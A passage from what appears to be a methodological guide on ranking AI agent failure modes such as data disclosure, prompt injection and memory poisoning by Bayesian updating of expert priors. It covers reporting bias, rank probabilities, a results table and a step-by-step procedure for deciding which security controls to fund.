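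Uneven reporting distorts severity estimates as well. Suppose that 5 of 100 incidents cost $1 million each and the other 95 cost $10,000 each. If all the large ones and a fifth of the small ones are recorded, the average recorded cost is about $216,000, but the true average is $59,500. An analyst who corrects the count for missing incidents but keeps the recorded average would overstate the total harm 3.6 times. The choice of what counts as one incident can have the opposite effect and understate the harm. *The Agent Incident Registry*, for example, gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

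### Ranks as probabilities

Data disclosure ranks first with an updated estimate of 5.2, and memory poisoning ranks second with 4.5. But the estimate for memory poisoning is very uncertain, and there is a 36% chance that its true rate is higher than data disclosure's. The team can report ranks as probabilities, as Lambros and Wilson did, by taking several thousand random draws from the three posteriors and ranking the failure modes in each draw.

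| Failure mode | First, all recorded | Top two, all recorded | First, one prompt injection in five recorded | Top two, one prompt injection in five recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | 62% | 97% | 24% | 73% |
| Prompt injection | 2% | 27% | 55% | 84% |
| Memory poisoning | 36% | 76% | 21% | 43% |

(Ranked by frequency, with the original 12 disclosures at full weight.)

If the team can afford two controls and is ranking by frequency, one should address data disclosure under either assumption about how many prompt injections are recorded. The other should address memory poisoning if all prompt injections are recorded, and prompt injection if only a fifth are. An audit of prompt injection reports could therefore change the decision, while a better estimate of how often data disclosure occurs probably wouldn't.

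The team should show the two assumptions separately unless it has independent evidence about which is more likely. The probabilities also depend on the experts' ranges being accurate. If the experts are overconfident, as most are in calibration tests, the true chances are closer together than those in the table.

### A procedure for ranking

1. Define each failure mode tightly enough to count, and decide whether the ranking is by frequency or by expected harm.
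2. Ask the experts for a median and a 90% range for each rate, in incidents per 1,000 deployment-years. Ask separately what share of incidents would be severe, and which past incidents they already know about.
3. Pool the experts with equal weights, or with calibration weights if they have answered enough suitable test questions. If they disagree widely, keep their priors separate and update the mixture.
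4. Work out how many deployment-years the prior is worth. If that is more than the experts could plausibly know, widen the prior. Add a vague component with about 10% of the weight.
5. Count only incidents that the experts had not already taken into account. Count exposure only for systems in which the failure could have happened.
6. Choose a low, a middle and a high reporting probability for each failure mode, using evidence that doesn't come from the same experts. Choose a discount for data from older systems. Write these down before calculating anything.
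7. Check each record against its prior. If the result is below the threshold, look for errors in the definitions, the exposure and the reporting probability before deciding that the experts were wrong.
8. Update each rate. For a single gamma prior with shape a and equivalent exposure b, the estimate is (a + sum of d × y) / (b + sum of d × r × T), where each period has y incidents, T deployment-years, a reporting probability r and a discount d. For a mixture, apply this to each component and reweight the components by how probable they made the record.
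9. If ranking by expected harm, update the share of severe incidents separately and multiply the rate by the resulting average cost.
10. Report the probability that each failure mode belongs among the number the budget can cover, once for each reporting assumption. Fund those that qualify under all of them, and spend money on better evidence where the assumptions lead to different choices.
11. Repeat the update every year and after any major change of model, starting from the discounted posterior. Consult the experts again when their prior has faded or a new kind of failure appears.
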